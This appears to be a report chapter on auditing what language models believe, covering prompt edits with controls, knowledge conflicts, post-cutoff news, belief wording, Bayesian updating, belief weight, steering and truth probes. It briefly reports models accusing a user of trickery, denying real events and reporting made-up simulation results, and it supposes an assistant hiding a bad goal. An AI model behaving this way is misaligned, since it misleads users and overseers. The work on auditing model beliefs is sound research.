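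## Changing the prompt and asking again

Once auditors decide what information to supply, the most direct way to find out what a model would believe is to put that information in the prompt and ask again. They only need to send the model text, so this works even on commercial models whose parameters and activations are secret. But it is easy to do badly, because a model's answers vary from run to run and almost any change to the prompt can shift them.

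### The procedure

1. The auditor fixes a proposition, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", and a behaviour that should depend on it, such as recommending amoxicillin. They also decide in advance how to score borderline replies, like "amoxicillin, unless the patient is allergic".
2. They run the original prompt many times, each time in a new conversation, and count how often the behaviour occurs. This is the baseline.
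3. They make the correcting edit and change nothing else.
4. They run the edited prompt the same number of times, again in new conversations, with the same model version, instructions and sampling settings.
5. They compare the two rates and work out how large a difference chance alone could produce.

New conversations matter because a model's earlier answer becomes part of its context. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models factual questions, such as who directed a film, after a sentence that gave a wrong answer. When the sentence and the question came in a single message, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer 98.4 per cent of the time. When the conversation already contained GPT-5.5's own answer, it gave the wrong one 84.0 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V3's rate fell further, from about 96 to 53 per cent. The longer conversations also announced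 that a new source disagreed, so the earlier answer may not explain the whole drop. Either way, correcting a model halfway through a conversation measures more than the effect of the new fact.

Even perfectly consistent baseline answers don't guarantee a firm belief. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2026) found that models could give the same correct answer every time and still abandon it after mild interference from the context.

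### Controls

An irrelevant edit of equal length shows the auditor roughly how much the answers shift merely because the prompt has changed. If the correction is "allergic to penicillin since childhood", the irrelevant edit might be "has worn reading glasses since childhood". In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave models science questions with a passage that belonged to a different question. GPT-3.5's average stated confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and its accuracy from 67 to 53 per cent. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 73 to 70 per cent. Both models are now old, but an irrelevant edit is easy to add as a control.

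The auditor can also try a false counterpart, an untrue sentence of the same form as the correction. For the hospital, it might be "allergic to sulfonamides since childhood", which names an unrelated family of antibiotics. The assistant has no way to detect that this is false, so it should believe the sentence but recommend amoxicillin as often as before. If it recommends amoxicillin as rarely as it does after the true correction, it is probably reacting to the word "allergic" regardless of the drug.

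With general knowledge, the false counterpart instead helps show whether the assistant is relying on more than the prompt. An auditor can tell the assistant in one conversation that co-amoxiclav contains amoxicillin, which is true, and in another that it contains doxycycline, which is false. If the assistant accepts both claims equally readily, it is following the prompt whatever it contains, but if it accepts only the true one, it is also drawing on what it learned in training.

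The auditor should also word each edit in several ways, and should ask about beliefs and request actions in separate conversations so that neither answer influences the other.

### An invented example

In this made-up case, an auditor runs the hospital assistant 30 times on each of three charts.

| Chart | Recommends amoxicillin | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with no allergy entry | 24 of 30 | 0.80 |
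| Penicillin allergy added | 9 of 30 | 0.30 |
| Irrelevant line of equal length added | 22 of 30 | 0.73 |

The correcting edit lowers the rate by 0.50. With n runs of each chart, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference between two rates is

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n],

which comes to 0.50 ± 0.22, or about 0.28 to 0.72. The irrelevant line lowers the rate by only 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.28, so chance could easily explain that change. Comparing the two edited charts with each other gives a difference of 0.43 and an interval of about 0.21 to 0.66. This is the fairest estimate of the effect of the allergy line's content, because both charts have an extra line.

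The auditor can be fairly confident that the allergy line makes the assistant recommend amoxicillin less often on this chart. But the interval accounts only for chance variation between runs, so the result may not hold for other patients or other ways of recording the allergy. The interval is also too wide to detect small effects. Halving its width would take about 120 runs of each chart.

The figures aren't enough to determine what the assistant believes. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp, easily checked beliefs. A fall in amoxicillin recommendations is a change in one such tendency. The auditor should also look for an explanation in the nine replies that still recommend amoxicillin, then ask the assistant about the allergy in another 30 conversations.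 If it reports the allergy every time, it probably isn't overlooking the new line.

Even if the assistant never recommended amoxicillin after the edit, that would not prove that its original recommendation was an honest mistake. An assistant with a bad goal might also switch drugs once the chart made amoxicillin an obvious error. Telling the two cases apart requires further edits to the prompt.

### Four responses to a supplied fact

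A model that reads a new fact may adopt it and use it in whatever it does next. It may treat the fact as true only for the purposes of the prompt, as a reader does when answering questions about a novel. It may check the fact against its existing knowledge and answer based on the result. Or it may reject the fact as a mistake or a trick.

The first two can produce identical answers. Jeripity Venkata distinguished them by giving models the same false sentence with different instructions. All five models gave the false answer essentially every time when told to use only the document, but the results were very different when they were told to use their own knowledge.

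| Model | Gave the false answer when told to use its own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude had mostly followed the sentence without adopting its claim. DeepSeek's result is harder to interpret, since it may have adopted the claim or just been worse at following the instruction. Unlike the first instruction, the second also warned that the document might contain errors, which gave the models a reason to distrust it.

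This test works for questions about film directors because the models have other knowledge to draw on. It makes little sense for a patient's allergy, which the assistant knows about only from the chart. In that case, the auditor can ask the assistant whether the patient really is allergic, and also give it a task that never mentions the chart. Citing the chart is not evidence that the assistant disbelieves the entry, since a doctor who believed it would cite the chart too.

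Fact-checking can make a model appear to have missed a statement it has read. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, used prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but ten open-weight models often answered no when X was false. In a sample of their reasoning, the models checked whether X was true about 43 per cent of the time. When X was false, they answered correctly in only 25 per cent of the cases where they had checked, compared with 76 per cent of the cases where they hadn't.

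Nguyen and Salim then changed the instructions to see whether fact-checking caused the errors. For prompts with "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false claims averaged 48 per cent. It rose to 81 per cent when they added a reminder that the job was not fact-checking, and fell to 37 per cent when they told the models to fact-check. So the models could often answer the question they were asked, but instead answered whether the claim was true. A hospital auditor can use a similar reminder to find out whether the assistant has read the allergy line. The answer will not show whether the assistant accepts the line as true, because the reminder tells it not to judge that.

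A model can be right to reject information it is given. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) points out that some information should change a model's beliefs, some should leave them unchanged, and some should be ignored.

### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

Early studies of such conflicts seemed to disagree. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models still gave the answer they had learned in training about 47 per cent of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models adopted it about 96 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata compares the two studies and attributes the gap to coherence, because a passage with one name swapped still describes the original person. That explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not vary the quality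 of the passages in the experiments.

If an auditor corrects only one line of a patient's chart, the chart may list a penicillin allergy on one page and "tolerates all antibiotics" on another, which gives the assistant a reason to doubt the corrected line. The auditor should correct every line that repeats the error, and test the assistant separately on charts that contain a real disagreement.

Models are also more likely to accept a false statement in the prompt when they have learned the fact less well. In the conversations where GPT-5.5 had already given its own answer, it switched to the false one for 95 per cent of the most obscure subjects and 71 per cent of the best known, judged by visits to their Wikipedia pages. Llama 4 Maverick's figures were 85 and 54 per cent. The prompt did not always contradict a fact the model had learned, because the models had answered only 40 to 62 per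 cent of the questions correctly without the false sentence.

The task can affect how a model responds to a changed prompt. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first found which of several acceptable answers a model consistently gave to a question. They then showed it passages that supported that answer, plausibly contradicted it, or contradicted it with something absurd. When GPT-5.2 was told to rely on its own knowledge, it chose its original answer 89.2 per cent of the time with a supporting passage, 71.8 per cent with an absurd contradiction and 33.7 per cent with a plausible one. When it was told to rely only on the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower for absurd passages than for supporting ones. The model was therefore mixing the two sources even when told to use one.

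These results seem to conflict with those for GPT-5.5, which almost always ignored a false sentence when told to use its own knowledge, but the studies used different models and different kinds of evidence. Jeripity Venkata used a bare assertion with a warning that it might be wrong. Sun and colleagues used whole passages from existing datasets in which more than one answer was acceptable, so a well-argued passage could give the model a good reason to reconsider. An auditor should not assume that "use your own knowledge" restores the belief a model had before it read a document. The baseline has to come from conversations that never contained the document.

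Studying a model's internals has not yet given researchers a simple way to control whether it relies on the context or its stored knowledge. They had identified attention heads, separate units of the attention mechanism, that seemed to favour one or the other. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found in 2025 that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly. Switching off a "memory head" therefore does not reliably make a model accept a correction.

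### News from after the training cutoff

The facts models most often lack are about recent events, because their training data contain nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. In principle, a model should easily accept information about these events, since its training data don't contradict it and the model only has to give up the assumption that the world has stayed the same.

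Models have denied real events. Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." According to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), that version's training data ended in September 2024, so it had no information either way, and the justified answer was "I don't know."

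The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Perplexity also failed, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not. But Claude's stored knowledge was not obviously better. Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Claude first replied that the invasion and capture had not happened as of its January 2025 cutoff, then searched the web and correctly summarized the morning's events.

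CJR asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the capture, and this time it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR attributes the change to ChatGPT's inconsistent decisions about when to search. The explanation is convincing, but the comparison was informal, and more coverage was available by the second date. A proper test would ask the question many times on the same day, with search on and off.

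Evidence in the prompt doesn't always have the same effect as search. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release, and it would not accept that the year was 2025. He showed it news articles and images. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes his account that the model accused him of trickery and gave reasons for calling real Wikipedia entries fake. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had started without internet access, and it accepted the date and apologised once it could look up current information. It may have given more weight to results it retrieved itself than to documents from a user, though a single conversation can't establish that.

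A model may also accept the evidence but draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes showing the model a security camera picture with the current date. The model thought the year was wrong. The user played along and eventually convinced it that he was writing from the future, so it could accept his information about 2025 while still believing it was April 2024. An auditor who asked only about events in 2025 might have concluded that the correction had worked.

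When testing a model on recent events, an auditor should state the current date in every version of the prompt, including the baseline. Otherwise the model has to work out the date and judge the event at the same time. The auditor should also control search, which can supply the missing fact during the baseline runs or refute a false counterpart. The auditor can turn search off, or save one set of results and reuse them in every run. An invented event that is as plausible as the real one makes a good false counterpart. The model has no stored knowledge of either event, so it should find both about equally credible if the sources look equally reliable.

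### How the wording matters

The "Do I believe that X?" questions come from KaBLE, a benchmark Mirac Suzgun and colleagues introduced in 2024. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the published version, in which newer models were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. KaBLE used only the verb "believe", but Nguyen and Salim tried 18 expressions and measured how much more accurate the models were when the claim was true.

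| Expression | Accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false claims (points) |
|---|---|
| "I vaguely remember that X" | +50 |
| "I am certain that X" | +49 |
| "I believe that X" | +28 |
| "I seriously doubt that X" | −14 |

The reversal for "I seriously doubt" fits their explanation. A user who doubts a falsehood is right, so a model that checks the claim will tend to answer yes. The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. For "I believe", the gap was 3 points for Gemma 3 27B and 61 for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, so no single correction factor would work for every model.

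Expressing certainty in a prompt can backfire. Among the five largest models, accuracy on false claims stayed at 73 per cent or above when users said they were 0 to 80 per cent confident, but fell by 18 to 48 points when they said they were 100 per cent confident. An auditor who writes "I am completely certain that the patient is allergic" may make the assistant check the claim instead of using it.

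In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would take on false claims, which is different from acknowledging that a user believes them. They wrote each of 3,462 false statements, such as "London is the capital of France", in 19 ways, and followed each with two yes-or-no questions. A model counted as following the prompt only if it affirmed the false answer and denied the true one. They left out facts that a model did not know beforehand, and analysed 16 open-weight models of up to about 30 billion parameters.

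Models followed some wordings significantly more often than chance rankings would predict, including suppositions, commands such as "Remember that", and appeals to authority. They were significantly less likely to follow weak claims ("might be"), reports of someone else's belief, and counterfactuals. Four wordings that an auditor might use had the following effects.

| Wording | What it asks of the model | Result in Du and colleagues' tests |
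|---|---|---|
| "Suppose X" | To reason from X without accepting it | Followed more than most wordings |
| "Assume X" | To reason from X, or to treat it as settled for the task | No separate result |
| "It is true that X" | To accept X on the writer's word | No separate result; plain "X" did not stand out |
| "According to the World Factbook, X" | To accept X because a named source supports it | Followed more than most wordings |

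The high rate for "suppose" doesn't necessarily show that the models changed their beliefs. If someone asks a model to suppose that London is the capital of France and then asks whether it is, the model can sensibly answer "yes" without believing it. The models were also right not to follow counterfactuals like "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France", because these don't claim that London is the capital of France.

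"Assume" is more ambiguous. A doctor who says "assume the patient is allergic" may be asking for caution while test results are pending, so an assistant could avoid penicillin without believing the allergy is likely. "It is true that" at least makes a claim about the world, but it gives the model no reason to accept it.

A cited document does give the model a reason to believe the new information. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source than from an anonymous one. But a citation also adds information of its own. A model may know what the cited work really says, and an assistant shown a letter from an allergy clinic can infer that someone was worried enough to refer the patient. An irrelevant letter from the same clinic would control for that.

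Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the false claims less than smaller ones did, and training models to follow instructions usually reduced this tendency too. Since every claim in these tests was false, this may be a sign of better judgement, and the models could be more willing to follow true corrections. For the hospital audit, the safest choice is to word the fact as it will appear in use, as a dated entry in the allergy field of the chart. The auditor can then present the same fact as a supposition and compare what the assistant writes on the pharmacy order in each case.

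## How far a belief should move, and how far it does

A faithful counterfactual belief should yield to further evidence by the right amount, as when a negative allergy test lowers the assistant's credence in a penicillin allergy from 0.95 to about 0.67. Bayes' theorem gives this answer, and its odds form makes the calculation easier:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

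The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence E if the hypothesis H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. The test is negative for 10 per cent of allergic patients and 95 per cent of others, so the ratio for a negative result is 0.10 / 0.95, or 2/19. A credence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. Multiplying these by 2/19 gives odds of 2 to 1, a credence of 0.67. A second, independent negative test would multiply the odds by 2/19 again, giving odds of 4 to 19, a credence of about 0.17.

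Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the same as adding the log of that ratio to the log odds. The same evidence should therefore shift the log odds by the same amount wherever they start, so researchers can check the size of a model's shift even if they disagree with its starting credence.

### The Bayesian coherence coefficient

For most evidence, nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, get around this by taking the ratio from the model itself. In one of their examples, a speaker in a conversation about literature is about to name a favourite author, either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The evidence is a remark that the speaker prefers social observers. The researchers measure three things in separate runs:

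- the probability of each name before the remark
- the probability of the remark if the speaker has already named one author or the other
- the probability of each name after the remark

For two candidates c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, this gives two quantities:

expected update = log[P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log[P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log[P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

In a perfectly Bayesian model the two would always be equal. The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between them across many cases.

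Imran and colleagues had GPT-4o write the material, which covered ten categories and yielded 6,460 comparisons. They tested models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5) that had only been pre-trained and had up to about 15 billion parameters. The coefficient ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Llama and Qwen models. It rose with the logarithm of model size (a correlation of 0.91) and with scores on four of six standard benchmarks.

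A model's updates can be much too small even when the correlation is high, because halving every update would leave the correlation unchanged. Imran and colleagues also report the gradient, which is how much the observed update grows for each unit of expected update. It should be 1, but it lay between 0.30 and 0.48. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had a gradient of 0.46, which means that evidence the model itself treats as favouring one candidate by 19 to 1 shifts the odds by a factor of only about 4. Such evidence would raise a credence from 0.5 to 0.79 instead of 0.95. Even the best model updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

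The cause of these small updates is unclear. They were smallest where the evidence sentences were least probable as text, so their size may partly reflect how the test measures credence. Imran and colleagues also doubt whether the probability of a string of words is a good guide to the beliefs a model acts on. The same problem arose with next-token probabilities for dice.

The coefficient also can't detect false beliefs about what the evidence means. A model that believed allergic patients usually test negative could update exactly as that belief implies and still reach a bad conclusion. Because the coefficient summarizes thousands of short exchanges in one figure, it can also miss a decline over a long exchange, like the worsening updates in the strategic games.

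### The average of future credences

A coherent believer's current credence must also equal the average of the credences it might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by their probabilities. If it expected its credence to fall on average, it should already have lowered it. Before the allergy test, for example, the assistant can work out that a negative result has a probability of about 0.14 and would lower its credence to 0.67, while a positive result has a probability of about 0.86 and would raise it to 0.997. The weighted average is 0.95, its current credence. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Yamin and colleagues checked a one-step version of this condition by comparing a model's stated risk with the average of the risks it gave with and without a missing fact.

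Falck, Wang and Holmes tested the condition by having models generate their own evidence, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). For example, they showed a model 50 coin tosses and had it continue the sequence. The tosses it makes up contain no information about the coin, so its prediction for a later toss should on average equal its prediction for the next one. The researchers compared the models with an ideal Bayesian observer on coin tosses, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short texts about whether patients had a symptom and a disease.

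With coins, most models satisfied the condition over 25 invented tosses, although GPT-4 often did not. Violations were more common over 100. In the bell-curve test that the paper presents in detail, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the condition, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so on the medical texts. As they saw more tosses, two of the models also became certain about the coin more slowly than they should have. These results all come from models that are now old.

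The failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than they look because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each toss would do so at least once in 63 per cent of sequences of 100 tosses, but in only 22 per cent of sequences of 25. Falck and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the shorter sequences.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for the same fault in ordinary question answering. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all earlier answers kept in the context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Collecting a few independent answers first and putting them in the prompt reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones.

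Less drift did not always mean better credences. On a test of common sense, five of these starter answers raised Llama's accuracy from 50 to 78 per cent, the same as when it answered once in the usual way. Its stated confidence also matched its accuracy less closely. The researchers stress that the martingale condition is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference, and that a stable belief may be false. For example, a model that kept its credence in the allergy at 0.95 whatever it read would meet the condition.

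### Reasoning and code

Newer models do much better when they can reason before answering. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) first tested whether models' credences were consistent with one another. If someone gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, a bookmaker can sell them a bet on each for a total of $1.10, and exactly one bet will pay $1. Philosophers call this guaranteed loss a Dutch book. Across 30 sets of related forecasting questions, three models were open to Dutch books more than half the time on nearly every type of test when each question was asked in a separate chat. When the questions were asked in a single chat, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

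In a single chat, the models could match their earlier answers. Related credences from separate conversations may therefore conflict even when nothing is wrong with the correction, so the auditor should measure how much they conflict both before and after the edit.

Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in two settings. In one, the model played Twenty Questions about animals, and the researchers compared its credences with those implied by its own judgements of each answer. In the other, it had to identify an invented protein from up to six experiments. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and described how the results of each experiment depended on the protein, so the correct credences could be calculated exactly.

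Without reasoning, all five models strayed far from the ideal after a few experiments, and ended up giving the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal agent choosing its own experiments did. With reasoning, the three newer models came very close to the exact answer on the proteins, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals. In a harder version that required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one but reported made-up results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

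These results show that models can calculate how far a belief should move when the prompt supplies the necessary probabilities. A hospital chart doesn't state how probable each entry would be if the patient were allergic, so an assistant also has to judge how strong the evidence is. When models made this kind of judgment, they tended to give indirect biological results too much weight.

### What a belief predicts and what it is worth

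Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses and another has seen it land heads 20 times in 40. Both give heads a probability of 0.5. If the next toss is heads, the first person should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51, a difference that their estimates before the toss would not have revealed.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief. Its weight is the number of new observations that the prediction is worth. An ideal observer who starts with no view about the coin, and then sees k heads in n tosses, gives heads a probability of

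p = (k + 1) / (n + 2),

and the weight of that belief is n. The researchers gave models beliefs about a coin by six routes, then added the same new tosses to see how far each belief moved.

| Route | What the model receives | Weight for an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The outcomes of 8 to 64 tosses, in order | The number of tosses |
| Summary | The total numbers of heads and tails | The number of tosses |
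| Told rate | A source's report of the probability of heads, with the source's past accuracy | Depends on how reliable the source is |
| Instruction | An order to assume a given probability | Unlimited |
| Steering | A record, plus a change to the activations that pushes the prediction up or down | That of a record with the same content |
| Transplant | A short record, with activations copied in from the end of a record of 64 | 64 |

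To measure the weight, the researchers vary both the old evidence and the new. Let π be the proportion of heads in the old evidence and κ the proportion in m new tosses, usually 16. They fit the model's final predictions with the equation

p = c + a·π + S·κ,

where c is a constant, a measures how much the old belief still matters, and S measures how much the new tosses matter. The weight is then

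w = m · a / S.

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 16 × 64/16 = 64. Because w is a ratio, it stays the same if a model squeezes all its answers towards one half, though this would lower the gradient in Imran and colleagues' test.

### Sixty-four observations in nine models

Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They mostly asked the models either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how probable heads was on the next toss. An ideal observer would give the same number for both, with the probability expressed as a percentage. It would also give equal weight to a record and a summary of the same 64 tosses. The table shows how much weight five of the models gave to each when they answered without reasoning.

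| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models treated the 64 tosses as if there were between 20 and 53 of them when shown a record, and between 9 and 151 when shown a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When asked about the next toss, they treated the record and the summary alike, but gave both less than half the weight they should have.

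Some of these weights are averages over very different answers. After Qwen3-235B read a summary and then 16 new tosses, 74 per cent of its answers about the next 100 tosses repeated the proportion in the summary. Most of its other answers took the new tosses into account in some way. The weight of 100 therefore doesn't describe how firmly the model held the belief on any one occasion.

Comparing matched answers supports the same point without the formula. The researchers took cases in which a model's estimates from a record and from a summary were within two percentage points of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran on their own computers, the estimate from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one from the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate from the record moved 2.5 times as far, and in Qwen3-32B both moved equally.

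The layout of new evidence also affected how far estimates moved. Llama 3.1 8B's prediction of the next outcome changed when 16 new tosses appeared on a separate line, but not at all when they continued the line of the old record. In several models, 16 new tosses moved the estimate about twice as far when the prompt gave only their totals. Changing the order of scientific evidence mostly had modest effects by comparison.

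Models were usually willing to revise a rate they had been told, but the weight they gave it depended heavily on the question. Llama 3.1 8B treated the rate as fixed when asked about the next 100 tosses, but gave it the weight of 54 observations when asked about the next toss. No model revised a rate it had been instructed to assume when asked about the next 100 tosses. This is the right response to such an instruction, but it matters for audits that introduce a correction with "assume".

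### Writing out the counts

When Li and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B reason before answering, the gap between records and summaries nearly disappeared. In direct answers, 64 tosses counted as 17 to 30 when presented as a record and as 16 to 107 when presented as a summary. After reasoning, they counted as 58 to 67 in either form.

The models' written reasoning explains why. In nearly every case, they wrote down the heads and tails counts from the old evidence, added the new ones, and worked out the answer from the total. When they miscounted, their answers followed the wrong count, as Qwen3.8-27B's did in 179 of the 183 cases where its miscount should have changed the answer. Counting a long record was also slow, and one model typically wrote over 11,000 tokens.

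Three commercial models came closer to the ideal. Whether the 64 tosses came as a record or a summary, Gemini 4 Argon gave them a weight of 58 to 64, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave them 66. GPT-6 Sol gave the record a weight of 67 to 72 but the summary only 39 to 49. Claude's reasoning can't be switched off, so its result may depend on the same written counting. The researchers switched reasoning off for the other two models but couldn't see what happened inside them.

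Li and colleagues propose that the open-weight models re-read the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count of their evidence. On this account, the weight they recover depends on the text and the question. In one test, the researchers hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from the later part of Llama 3.1 8B's context. The model had already processed the remaining 16 tosses with the hidden ones in view, yet the weight fell to 29 per cent of its original value. If the model had stored a count as it read, the weight should have fallen less. This is good evidence for the proposal in one small model, but nobody has yet traced the mechanism inside a network.

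### Beliefs written into the activations

Steering, or changing a model's activations to push it towards a certain output, is a way to give a model a belief without adding text. Li and colleagues averaged the activations produced by coin-toss records with 75 per cent heads and subtracted the average for records with 25 per cent heads. They then added the difference to the model's activations once, near the end of a 16-toss record. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed the prediction about as much as changing the record itself would have.

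After 16 new tosses, Llama 3.1 8B kept at most 12 per cent of the steered belief and Qwen3-8B at most 24 per cent. They kept 42 and 43 per cent of beliefs formed from ordinary records. The steered belief stayed in place when the researchers added a passage about a town library instead of the tosses, which shows that the evidence had undone it rather than the extra text.

Unlike the other two models, Qwen3.8-27B kept more of the steered belief (34 to 61 per cent) than of an ordinary one (29 per cent). Three-quarters of its layers use a running summary of earlier text instead of the text itself, which may help a steered belief persist. However, the researchers steered no other model of this design, and Qwen3.8-27B is also newer and larger than the other two.

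Attempts to increase a short record's weight alone by changing the model's activations failed. One attempt added the difference between activations for records of 64 and 8 tosses to the activations for a short record. In Llama 3.1 8B, the short record's weight stayed between 3 and 5 observations, while a real record of 64 tosses had a weight of 17 observations. Copying activations from the end of a long record into a short one did not raise the short record's weight either.

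### A worked example

Suppose a coin has landed heads 48 times in 64 tosses, and 16 new tosses bring only 4 heads. An ideal observer's estimate of the probability of heads falls from 49/66, or 0.74, to 53/82, or 0.65.

Now suppose that two models read a summary of the 64 tosses and both report 0.74. For one model the summary is worth 9 observations and for the other 151, the two extremes in Li and colleagues' results. If each combines the old rate of 0.75 with the new tosses as an ideal observer would, but gives the old rate a weight of w, its new estimate is

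(0.75w + 4 + 1) / (w + 16 + 2).

| Weight of the old belief | Estimate before the new tosses | Estimate after them |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 64 (ideal observer) | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 151 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The first model now assigns tails a higher probability than heads, while the second model's estimate has hardly changed. The calculation is simplified, because an observer who had only nine tosses would have started slightly lower, at about 0.70.

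### Adding evidence after a correction

The same thing could happen in a hospital where the assistant's file shows that a drug cured 16 of the last 64 chest infections, when it really cured 48. After the auditor corrects the figure, two assistants both estimate a cure rate of about three in four and recommend the drug. The drug then cures only 4 of the next 16 patients. If the hospital uses the drug whenever the expected cure rate is above one half, an assistant that gives the file a weight of 9 will stop recommending it, while one that gives the file a weight of 151 will still recommend it. An auditor who stopped after the correction would have reported that the two assistants held the same belief.

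The auditor can estimate the weight with four versions of the file, which pair the original or corrected figures with new results of either 4 cures in 16 patients or 12 in 16. Because the old cure rates differ by 0.5 and so do the new ones, the weight is 16 times the average effect of the correction divided by the average effect of the new results. If correcting the file raises the final estimate by 0.20 and the better results raise it by 0.30, the model gives the old figures the weight of only about 11 patients. For an ideal observer, the two effects would be about 0.39 and 0.10, which gives a weight of 64 patients.

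A single fact, such as whether a patient has an allergy, has no rate to estimate, so it needs a different check. An ideal believer's next credence depends only on its present credence and the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. The auditor can ask the assistant how likely the allergy is, how often the allergy test misses a real allergy, and how often it is negative in patients without one. The auditor then uses the odds form of Bayes' theorem to calculate what the credence should be after a negative test, and compares that with the assistant's credence once the result is in the chart. If the credence barely moves, the assistant may have taken the correction as an instruction, or may suspect that the chart is artificial.

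The precautions for correcting a chart, such as natural wording and an irrelevant edit as a control, apply to the later evidence too. The auditor should let the assistant reason before answering only if the hospital does. Stating the correction's source also helps, because a bare "allergic to penicillin" could come from a specialist's test or a relative's vague memory, and an assistant that gives it little weight may have guessed the second.

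## Reading truth judgements from activations when the information changes

An assistant told that a patient is allergic to penicillin may believe the correction but keep prescribing amoxicillin, or stop prescribing it without believing the correction. An auditor with access to the model's activations can look there for signs of which statements the model treats as true, usually with a truth probe. Ideally, the probe's reading for "this patient is allergic to penicillin" would rise when the allergy is added to the chart and stay the same when irrelevant information is added.

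### How a truth probe works

Researchers start with statements known to be true or false, about half of each. They run the model on each statement and save its activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because attention has carried information there from the whole sentence. The activations for each statement form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The probe is a direction in that space, chosen so that true statements lie towards one end and false ones towards the other.

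The simplest method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. If θ is the resulting direction and x is a new statement's activation, measured from the overall average, the probe's reading is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x)).

Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. Then θ is (2, −1) and the overall average is (2, 1.5). A new statement at (2.5, 1) differs from that average by (0.5, −0.5), so θ·x is 1.5 and the reading is 0.82.

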